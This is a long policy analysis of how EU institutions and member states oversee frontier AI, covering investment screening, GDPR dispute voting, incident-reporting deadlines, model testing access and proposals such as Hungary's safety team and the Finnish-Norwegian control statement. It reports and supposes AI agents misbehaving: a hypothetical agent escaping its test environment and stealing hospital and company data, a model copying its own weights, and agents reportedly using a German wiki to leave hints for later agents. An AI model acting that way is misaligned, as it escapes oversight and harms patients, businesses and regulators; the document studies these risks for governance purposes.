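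The Commission closed 88% of the 2025 cases within 15 calendar days and issued an opinion on at most 13 of the 667. How governments responded to those opinions is mostly secret. The Commission says in its report that transparency about individual deals is "neither possible nor appropriate" because of the security interests involved. The 2019 regulation required governments to give an opinion due consideration, but they had to explain not following it only when the investment affected an EU programme or project. Outsiders can therefore measure how much governments communicate with each other, but not whether this has changed any decisions.

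National discretion had one outer limit, the freedom of establishment, which the Court of Justice enforced in *Xella* in 2023. Hungary had blocked a building-materials group with a parent company in Bermuda from buying a gravel quarry through its Hungarian subsidiary. The Court held that the regulation did not cover investments by an EU company and that Hungary had breached the freedom of establishment. National Law Review's *Harmonised, But Not Uniform* says the ruling made an existing loophole clearer, because foreign investors could buy through a European subsidiary.

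The replacement, Regulation 2026/1386, closes the loophole. It entered into force in July 2026 and will apply from 17 January 2028, four years after the Commission proposed it. Every government will then have to maintain a screening system and require prior approval for investments in a minimum list of sectors. The list includes AI, but mainly general-purpose AI relevant to space or defence, according to Mondaq's *Shaping Investments Into EU Strategic Sectors*. Governments will also be able to review some investments up to five years after completion.

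Member states still make the final decision under the new regulation on foreign investment screening. In May 2025 Parliament wanted to let the Commission intervene when governments disagreed about a risk, but the adopted regulation gives the Commission no veto (Mondaq, *EU Adopts Mandatory Foreign Investment Screening Overhaul*). Governments instead accepted a stronger duty to explain their decisions, which Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *New EU regulation on the screening of foreign investments* (2026) calls a "more stringent comply or explain principle". Parliament approved the compromise by 508 votes to 64.

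Binding law thus came after governments had done most of what it requires. The regulation will still force many to widen their rules, but none had to create a system against its will. On 5G, the Commission is trying to bind governments that have resisted for six years, which helps explain why that negotiation is so much harder.

### A lead authority that others can outvote

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. When a company handles personal data in several member states, the authority in the country of its main European establishment leads the case. For Meta, Google, TikTok and many other technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

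The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority does not accept an objection and cannot settle the dispute, it must refer the case to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it cannot reach two-thirds within two months. The lead authority must then adopt a final decision that follows the Board's.

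Ireland opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data and shared it with other Facebook companies. On 24 December 2020 it sent round a draft decision that proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected. They thought that the draft missed some of the breaches and that the fine was too low. They also disputed Ireland's treatment of non-users' phone numbers, which the app collected from its users' contact lists and converted into codes that Ireland did not regard as personal data.

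Talks failed, so Ireland referred the dispute to the Board in June 2021. On 28 July the Board sided with the objectors on most of the important points. It found that the codes were personal data and told Ireland to find additional breaches, take the turnover of the whole Facebook group into account, and set a higher fine. It also made Ireland cut the planned deadline for WhatsApp to comply from six months to three. The Board left the amount of the fine to Ireland, which announced on 2 September that it had settled on €225 million, four and a half times the top of its original range.

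The vote therefore worked as the law intended, and the outcome for WhatsApp did not depend on one authority's preferences. But the process took 32 months, and for the first 24 the other authorities had no draft to object to. WhatsApp also sued the Board. The General Court refused to hear the case in 2022, ruling that WhatsApp could only challenge Ireland's final decision. In February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and sent the case back, so more than seven years after the inquiry began, the judges had still not decided whether the Board was right.

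Authorities rarely need the Board to vote. By November 2023, lead authorities had circulated about 1,500 draft decisions, and the Board had adopted nine binding decisions to settle disputes. Many of the drafts concerned minor cases, but a lead authority that expects to lose a vote also has a reason to compromise early. The disputes that reached the Board were often large. In July 2022, Ireland proposed ordering Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, without fining it. The Board required a fine, which Ireland set at €1.2 billion in May 2023.

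A lead authority must follow the Board, but it has a lot of control over what it investigates and how quickly. In December 2022 the Board told Ireland to open a new investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data. Ireland asked the General Court to annul the instruction, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers, but lost in January 2025.

In an emergency, other authorities can act sooner by taking provisional measures in their own country for up to three months, and they can ask the Board for an urgent decision. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, used this power in July 2023 to restrict Meta's use of people's behaviour to target advertising. That October the Board told Ireland to extend the ban to all the countries that apply the GDPR.

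In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or up to 27 months in a complex case. It must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so they can argue about the scope of an investigation before it is finished. On this timetable Ireland would have missed the normal deadline in the WhatsApp case by nine months but met the extended one. The reform should therefore help more with neglected cases than with difficult ones.

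### What would work for frontier AI

Leaving the final decision to each government makes sense for a factory or a phone mast because it stands in one country. A developer can offer a frontier model in all 27 member states at once, and an attacker can use it from whichever country is most permissive. If ten governments restricted a dangerous model and 17 did not, as happened with 5G suppliers in 2023, the restriction would achieve little. National choice is easier to defend for governments' own purchases, because one ministry's refusal to buy a model does not make it more available elsewhere.

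A lead authority would also suit frontier AI poorly, because there are so few developers that one or two countries would probably lead nearly every case, much as Ireland does under the GDPR. The AI Act avoids this by having the Commission supervise developers directly. The data protection board's vote deserves more attention, because it lets other authorities correct one that is too lenient. It would be difficult to copy exactly, since that board binds national authorities, whereas an AI Board with the same power would have to overrule the Commission, whose independence the treaties protect. Legislators could more safely copy Norway's emergency power and let a national authority restrict a model for three months while the Commission examines it.

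Such a power can also be used against developers from outside the EU. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so the Italian authority did not have to defer to a lead authority. The company blocked the service in Italy, gave users more information and more control over their data, and restored it four weeks later. That was much faster than the WhatsApp case, but the order applied only in Italy. The other authorities responded by setting up a task force.

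Foreign ownership is a bigger obstacle when the remedy is to exclude a supplier altogether. Operators that dropped Huawei could buy from Sweden's Ericsson or Finland's Nokia. Europe has far fewer substitutes for the leading American models, even if switching models is usually cheaper than replacing thousands of antennas. Governments would also have to consider retaliation. They have just abandoned a power to name risky countries because they feared China's response, and they trade even more with the United States.

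Rules based on what a model can do, as the AI Act's systemic-risk rules mostly are, avoid singling out a country. Industry groups want CSA2 to take a similar approach. In a letter described by the Greek technology site InfoCom, associations of telecoms operators, carmakers, cloud companies and others warned against excluding openly released AI models because of their country of origin. They argued that Europe could end up dependent on a few proprietary models that also come from outside the EU. The groups have a commercial interest in keeping cheap models available, but the risk of dependence is real.

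Most of these timetables are too slow for models that developers replace within months. By the end of a 32-month investigation or a 36-month phase-out, hardly anybody would still be using the model that caused the concern. Only investment screening, with a routine deadline of 15 days, is fast enough, and the small number of frontier developers would help keep the caseload manageable. But an investor that needs approval has to wait for an answer, whereas the AI Act lets a developer release a model without approval. Governments could comment on a model before its release only if developers had a new duty to notify them early enough.

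The duty to explain would be easier to apply to frontier AI. A government that disagreed with the others about a model could keep its decision but would have to give reasons, as investment authorities must from 2028. Governments that refuse a binding vote would probably accept this, though secret reasons put less pressure on them than public ones. Publishing which governments have taken part would also help. The Commission was able to argue for binding 5G rules because a progress report had shown that only ten governments had restricted any supplier. It has published no such count for outbound investment.

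## How test results and incident reports move between capitals

Governments need to know roughly the same facts to explain their disagreements about a dangerous model or help each other after an attack. But at present, the developer reports to the AI Office, the victim of a break-in reports to authorities in its own country, and a government laboratory that has tested the model does not have to report to anyone abroad.

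| Information | Who has it first | Who must pass it on | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | The developer, or a public institute that tests the model | The developer, to the AI Office on request | A public institute can keep its own results |
| Serious incidents | The developer or the victim | The developer, to the AI Office; larger victims in important sectors, to a national cybersecurity authority | The cybersecurity authority need not tell the AI Office |
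| Vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) | Whoever finds the flaw | The software's manufacturer, once attackers are using the flaw | An AI developer that finds a flaw in another company's software has no general duty to report it |
| Threat intelligence (who is attacking, and how) | Intelligence services, security companies and AI developers | Almost nobody | Most sharing is voluntary |

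Developers also share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A competitor in California may therefore hear about a dangerous capability before any European authority does.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU product-security law, requires software manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The reporting rules were due to apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer has 24 hours to warn a national response team and ENISA, and the team normally alerts its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The law refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as one if its developer meant no harm.

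### What a developer must report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, but sets no deadline in hours or days. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

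Breaking into a server is not on that list. If the intruder copied patients' records, the developer would probably have to report the break-in, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If the intruder only read a company's source code, the developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred.

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice closes this gap for companies that have signed it by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents they report. It also sets reporting deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

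| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response, though the developer may omit details it does not yet know. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks and send a final report, with a root-cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

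Most near misses fall outside the reporting system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count an event as an incident if it could have caused harm, even if it did not. The Code requires information about near misses only when they form part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. An agent that escaped from its test environment and harmed nobody might therefore never appear in a report, although the next escape could be much worse.

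### A break-in in two countries, hour by hour

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code is testing an AI agent in Oregon. The model behind the agent is already on sale in the EU. At nine o'clock on a Monday morning, the agent escapes, breaks into the servers of a large Belgian hospital and copies patient records. By the afternoon it has also copied the customer list of a Portuguese software company with 20 staff.

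The hospital has to follow NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive that mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health, energy and transport. The software company is too small to be covered. Both have to follow the GDPR, which requires an organisation to report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

| Hour | What happens | Who learns of it |
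|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital's servers | Nobody |
| 6 | The agent enters the Portuguese company's servers | Nobody |
| 30 | Hospital staff discover the theft | The hospital |
| 48 | The developer finds both break-ins in its logs | The developer |
| 54 | The hospital's 24-hour early warning under NIS2 is due | Belgium's cybersecurity authority |
| 60 | The developer decides to email the Portuguese company | The Portuguese company |
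| 102 | The hospital's 72-hour notices under NIS2 and the GDPR are due | Belgium's cybersecurity and data protection authorities |
| 132 | The Portuguese company's 72-hour notice under the GDPR is due | Portugal's data protection authority |
| 168 | The developer's five-day report under the Code is due | The AI Office |

In the early warning, the hospital must say whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected. The 72-hour notice adds a first assessment of the damage, and a final report follows within a month.

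From hour 48 the developer is the only party that knows the two break-ins have the same cause, and it also has the longest reporting deadline. If everyone used all the time available, the AI Office would hear a week after the first break-in, later than any national authority in the table. Article 55's requirement to report "without undue delay" might call for an earlier report, but the Commission would have to show that five days was too long even though it had endorsed the Code.

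When a significant incident concerns two or more member states, NIS2 requires the national authority to inform the others and ENISA without undue delay. Here Belgium cannot warn Portugal, because nobody in Belgium knows that the agent went there. Neither Article 55 nor the Code's reporting rules require the developer to warn its victims, so the Portuguese company finds out early only because the developer chooses to tell it. Because the company is outside NIS2, Portugal's cybersecurity authority may never receive a formal notice.

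The developer's own report may not reach many officials either. The "national authorities" in Article 55 are those that governments designate under the AI Act, not cybersecurity teams. Belgium was among the six states that had not designated one by November 2026. The Act does not expressly require the AI Office to forward the report to cybersecurity officials in either country, and NIS2 and the GDPR do not require those officials to tell the AI Office what they know. Hungary has proposed a network of contacts in the capitals, which the next section covers.

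The rules are clearer for high-risk applications. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. They have seven days to take appropriate measures after a provider notifies them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains these duties but does not cover those of model developers. Reports under Article 73 will probably be rare before December 2027, when many of the high-risk rules begin to apply.

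If the model in the example were not yet on sale, the developer could invoke the Act's exclusion for pre-release tests. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters ties the reporting duty itself to market access. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. *Recital 115* gives the Commission some support, since it calls for a report when a model's "development or use" causes a serious incident.

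### Whether the simplification laws changed the deadlines

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change this timetable, because it did not amend NIS2 or the GDPR, and the Code's deadlines are not in the Act.

On the same day in November 2025, however, the Commission proposed a second omnibus, on data and cybersecurity. It would extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require a report only if a breach is likely to put people at high risk. The 72-hour deadline applies until Parliament and the Council adopt the change. In the example, the hospital's data-breach notice would be due at hour 126 instead of 102. The Portuguese company might not have to report the loss of a customer list, in which case no Portuguese authority would be entitled to hear about the attack.

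The second omnibus would also create a single online portal, run by ENISA, for filing several kinds of notice. The hospital would have less paperwork while its staff were dealing with the break-in, but the portal would help the AI Office only if the law gave the Office access to the notices.

### Reporting in practice

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The Commission had received OpenAI's notification by 23 July, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Code's five days run from when OpenAI learned that its models were responsible, so the gap of up to two weeks does not by itself show that the notification was late.

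OpenAI was less forthcoming about DseWiki, a little-used German website for software developers. OpenAI's agents used the site between 11 May and 2 July to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the hijacked German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says he would not disclose when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the researchers had found the agents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later that month, says OpenAI did not report this incident, but the spokesperson's on-the-record statement is better evidence.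 Euractiv also suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since the company sent no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems.

OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. That is a fair description of public disclosure, but the Code that OpenAI signed already sets a standard for reporting serious incidents to the regulator.

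In November the Commission still had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU had been affected, so national authorities had apparently not given it a full answer.

### The cyber-crisis networks

Governments work together on large cyberattacks through two permanent networks. In the CSIRTs network, national computer security incident response teams exchange technical information, such as the addresses an attack comes from. EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, connects the officials who manage cyber crises in each capital and brief their political leaders. NIS2 gives both networks a legal basis, and ENISA runs their secretariats.

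The Commission is an observer in the CSIRTs network. It becomes a full participant in EU-CyCLONe when a large-scale incident is likely to have a significant impact on the sectors that NIS2 covers. An incident is large-scale if it exceeds one state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two states. The theft of the records and customer list in the example might not qualify, but an agent's shutdown of hospitals in both countries would. The AI Office has no seat of its own in either network but could contribute through the Commission's.

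In June 2025 the Council adopted the Cyber Blueprint, a recommendation on managing cyber crises that updated one from 2017. It describes what each body should do from detection to recovery, and how an incident should move from the technical teams to EU-CyCLONe and then to ministers. It also encourages joint exercises and cooperation with NATO. The Blueprint is not binding, and even NIS2, which is, does not require a government to supply information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

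A state that needs more help can ask for private specialists from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which a 2025 regulation created and ENISA operates. These arrangements are designed for an attacker whom defenders have to identify and keep out. The quickest way to stop the agent in the example is for its developer to switch it off, but the response teams may not know which company to call. The AI Office is in regular contact with the main developers, but it might not yet know about the attack.

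### Who can test a frontier model

The AI Office has the strongest legal authority to test models, but only about 35 specialists to work on the most powerful ones. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million in contracts to help evaluate risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Contractors can add skills quickly, but the Office still needs staff who can judge their work.

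France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. It has no separate legal status and coordinates the work of existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps to direct INESIA, which probably gives it better access to classified information but may also make it more reluctant to share results.

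Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has technical staff who work on AI, while Spain's AI agency, AESIA, mainly supervises. Few other member states have a public body that could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. When ten members set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, France and the EU itself were the only members from the Union.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is better equipped than any of these, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, but developers have given it access voluntarily, often before release. The institute tested Mythos before its launch and was the only known body outside the United States with early access, according to the press report *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*.

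The AI Office has no right to see the British results. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* reports that in September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen committed the EU to joint work with the United Kingdom, Canada and others on evaluation, verification and early warning. The EU and the United Kingdom already have an agreement to protect the classified information they exchange. The AI Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable arrangements. The British institute is not a regulator, so the Commission might need another legal route to share what it learns from developers with the institute.

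### Who had access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Twelve technology companies and about 40 other organisations received it first, according to Heise's *Anthropic*, which cites Politico. Of eight European cybersecurity agencies that Politico asked, only the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic. The Decoder reported that the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given her agency useful insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it.

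In May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission would use its August enforcement powers to get access if necessary. Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected early users (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

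Some of the remaining delay was on the European side. The EU first had to arrange secure access, a source told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Swissinfo reports that in late July the Commission was still negotiating how to test the model without endangering essential infrastructure or letting Anthropic obtain sensitive information. The US government also had a say. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that it authorised the release of a newer version, Mythos 5, to a group of trusted American organisations in late June.

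On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that ENISA also had access to two restricted or recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA did not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

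Little else is public, mostly statements by spokespersons and reports citing unnamed officials. ENISA's access is well established, but the terms and any results do not appear to be public. For national agencies, the best evidence is Politico's April survey, and an agency that has gained access since may have reasons to keep it secret. It is also unclear how much ENISA may tell the AI Office or the 27 governments.

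The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argued in June that the AI Office should be able to test offensive cyber capabilities itself. It objected that the EU had to ask a private American company for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. In-house testers would make the AI Office less dependent on developers' assessments, though the testers would still need access to the model.

### Keeping results at home or pooling them

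A full report on a model like Mythos could contain working attack code, unpatched flaws, or details of the systems a government most fears losing. Sharing the report more widely makes a leak more likely. If the AI Office and 27 governments each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%.

Governments also receive intelligence from allies on condition that they do not pass it on. If INESIA used British or American material to design a test, France might be unable to share the results with the other 26 governments. A developer that voluntarily gives an institute access may also stop if it expects confidential details of its model to reach every EU government.

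Separate national testing would spread the few qualified people too thinly. Developers facing 27 sets of requests would probably favour the largest countries, as when Germany's agency got talks about Mythos and others got nothing. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates a bottleneck that can affect Europe's technological sovereignty. A single European contact would give developers fewer requests to answer and small states a better chance of learning the results.

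Pooling test results can also expose mistakes that a government would have no reason to look for if it saw only its own team's result. For example, if two teams disagree about whether a model can attack a power grid, one of them may have counted refusals differently or given the model weaker tools.

Most governments do not need the most dangerous details. A hospital in Slovakia, for example, can update vulnerable software without knowing how to attack it. Response teams already mark documents under the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels range from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). An institute could send the AI Office a red report with the full results and give other governments an amber version for limited circulation. The amber version would describe the model's capabilities, the testers' confidence and the repairs needed. The institute's own government would still decide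 what went into each version, so a government that distrusted the others could remove almost everything useful from the amber report.

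## Current proposals for stronger common oversight

Between September and December 2026, European governments proposed several changes to who tests frontier models and who hears about their failures, in a discussion paper, a letter, joint declarations and remarks to the press. The Commission has not turned any of these proposals into a draft law, so a good deal still depends on how they are drafted.

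### Hungary's safety team and contact points

Hungary published a non-paper in October. Its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, described the main idea in remarks carried by the Hungarian news site 444. EU experts would form a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) and join developers' work while a model was still being developed and tested. They would assess the risks and could slow or stop development if they considered the model too dangerous. Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

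Politico's account of the paper, relayed in Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, also includes a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model. It describes the evaluators as independent, selected in advance and security-cleared. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that they would have to be present in frontier laboratories.

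The AI Office can already test a model, and the Commission can restrict its sale. Neither can place staff inside a company or halt a training run. Adding those two powers would need legislation, most likely an amendment to the AI Act under Article 114, which requires a qualified majority in the Council and Parliament's agreement. The amendment would also have to narrow the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. It would be most open to legal challenge where a developer never intended to sell the model.

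The leading developers also train their models mostly in the United States, where EU officials cannot exercise public powers without American consent. The EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe. It does something similar with medicines, where a foreign manufacturer that turns away European inspectors risks losing the European market. FAST could gain access to OpenAI or Anthropic on those terms, but the EU still could not enforce an order to stop training in California, as it could against Mistral in Paris. The strictest part of the plan would therefore most affect the European developers that governments want to help.

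The team's powers would also depend on whom it works for. If its members belonged to the AI Office, the commissioners themselves would have to adopt any order to stop, while independent evaluators could only advise them. A separate agency with broad discretion to decide which risks are tolerable would conflict with the limits on delegation. An order to stop, whoever issued it, would restrict the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, so the law would need published criteria and fast judicial review.

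Without a deadline like the one behind the Omnibus, a reasonable guess is that the amendment would take two to three years from a Commission proposal, which is less than the AI Act took, though there is no close precedent. The plan could easily fail before then, because only the Commission can propose the amendment and it maintains that the present rules are fit for purpose. Governments would have little say over FAST's decisions, but they would influence its membership because national authorities grant security clearances.

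A weaker version could start without a law if a developer invited the team in, though the developer could also ask the team to leave. Tanács pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed bringing independent experts into development and testing.

The contact points would be much easier to set up. The Council could recommend them by qualified majority within a few months, or the Commission could do so alone, and each government would choose its own office. When the agent in the earlier example broke into a Belgian hospital and a Portuguese software company, officials in Brussels and Lisbon would at least have known whom to call. But they would first have had to learn that the break-ins were connected, and a recommendation cannot oblige the developer to tell them. Some governments would probably also be late in choosing an office, as many were in appointing their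 AI authorities.

### The Finnish and Estonian letter

Finland and Estonia wrote their letter for the leaders' meeting in Dublin, and Politico published its contents the day before. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, the two governments asked for EU-level arrangements to handle serious AI incidents and for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. They also wanted investment in European frontier models, partly because they thought it would give Europe more influence over how AI develops.

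Governments could set up much of the incident response by recommendation. The Council could add a part on AI to the Cyber Blueprint, its 2025 recommendation on managing cyber crises. It adopted the Blueprint just over three months after the Commission proposed it. The new part could set out when the AI Office should alert national response teams and list the people at each developer who can switch an agent off. Each government could still withhold information or decline to help. A binding duty to share intelligence would raise the national security reservation again, and many governments would oppose it for that reason.

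Evaluation capacity depends more on money and staff than on new powers. The Commission could hire more testers for the AI Office through the annual EU budget, which Parliament and the Council approve together, with the Council acting by qualified majority. It could also appoint more outside evaluators under Article 92 of the AI Act. A permanent institute would probably need a regulation under Article 114 TFEU. The ENISA judgment supports using that article as long as the institute mainly advises and does not give orders.

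Long-term funding would be harder to secure because the Council must agree unanimously on the spending limits in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. One government could delay the funding over an unrelated grievance. Until the funding is approved, national bodies such as France's INESIA and Germany's BSI could agree on common test methods without any EU law, and decide case by case which results to share.

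### Estonia's single supervisory authority

Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, would go further than the letter and have the EU establish a central AI oversight authority, ERR News reported. This could mean giving the AI Office the work national authorities now do, or creating a new agency. Either would need legislation, probably under Article 114.

The EU has recently built something comparable for financial crime. The Commission proposed an Anti-Money Laundering Authority under Article 114 in July 2021, and Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation in May 2024. The authority opened in Frankfurt in 2025 and is due to begin direct supervision in 2028, more than six years after the proposal. It will directly supervise only about 40 high-risk financial institutions that operate in several countries, and national supervisors will keep the rest. An AI authority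 on this model would fit Estonia's request in February 2026 that the AI Office handle only cross-border cases, but Estonia would still need an authority of its own.

A full transfer would reopen the dispute over the Omnibus. Austria, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden all had reservations about the AI Office's larger role, and together they have about 36% of the EU's population, just enough to block a law. Some of them might not vote against a different design, and an authority that served only the governments that wanted it might pass. Banking supervision offers a precedent, because Bulgaria and Croatia chose to place their banks under the European Central Bank in 2020, before either had adopted the euro. Small states short of specialists could do the same with AI, while Germany kept its own regulators. The AI Act would still need an amendment, since it obliges every government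 to have an authority.

### The September statement on control of frontier AI

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised a joint statement on frontier AI in September. Støre recruited some of the signatories by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that he would join, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, citing The Wall Street Journal.

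*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capability levels.

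Counts of the statement's signatories differ. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, including two Finnish leaders and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The Dutch government published the statement a day later with 21 countries and the Commission as signatories, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Eight of the countries on the original list are EU members.

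| Position on 21 September 2026 | EU member states |
|---|---|
| Signed (8) | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain |
| Had not signed (19) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |

Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, and some of the 19 may be among them. By November, leaders of more than 30 countries had signed, according to ERR News' *Estonian PM*. A missing signature is also poor evidence of opposition, since Hungary was not on the first list but has a stricter plan of its own. The organisers deliberately did not ask for a pause or slowdown, as InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports, whereas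 FAST could impose one.

The signatories call the testing "mandatory" but address their request to companies, so it is unclear who would make the tests compulsory. The AI Act already requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them. The EU would have to amend the Act through the ordinary legislative procedure to require an independent test before release and to let someone delay the release of a model that failed. The eight EU signatories have about 38% of the EU's population, so they could block a law but are far from being able to pass one. With France and Italy they would represent enough people, but they would still need five more governments.

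Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the 27 governments or legally bind the Commission. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it first. A political appeal is different from a memorandum, but the case shows that the Commission cannot set EU foreign policy on its own. Her signature may still help governments that want an amendment, since it would be hard for her to oppose compulsory testing after signing.

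Creating an international institution would require a treaty. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council would authorise the negotiations and conclude the agreement for the EU, usually by qualified majority and with Parliament's consent. If the treaty also covered national security, member states would probably have to become parties themselves, and each could refuse to ratify it.

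InfoCom reports that Stubb would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Eisenhower proposed that agency in December 1953, and it began in July 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. The current American government is much less willing. Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, reporter.gr reports, and one of his advisers told the Security Council that new global governance structures should not constrain the technology. China had not signed the statement either. A body without the United States and China could still compare tests and collect incident reports, but it could not verify what most frontier developers were doing.

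Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects to the whole approach. He told a news agency, in a report published by cash.ch as *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that a global agreement would take years. Governments, he said, could already enforce EU law and laws against computer attacks, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that the Commission has hardly used its powers. But the AI Act contains no prison sentences, and the EU's directive on computer attacks covers intentional break-ins, so it would be hard to prosecute an executive whose AI agent escaped by accident.

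The request for shared incident reports could produce results sooner. At an online meeting of signatories in late October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot that included near misses, as aviation safety reporting does. Companies do not currently have to report most near misses to any European regulator, so even a small pilot would add information. However, governments could share only what they knew themselves or what companies volunteered.

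### Enhanced cooperation among at least nine states

If the 27 member states cannot agree, a smaller group can sometimes use EU institutions and EU law without the rest. This is known as enhanced cooperation, and Article 20 of the Treaty on European Union requires at least nine member states to take part. The September statement had eight signatories at launch, one fewer than the minimum. Hungary or France could be the ninth.

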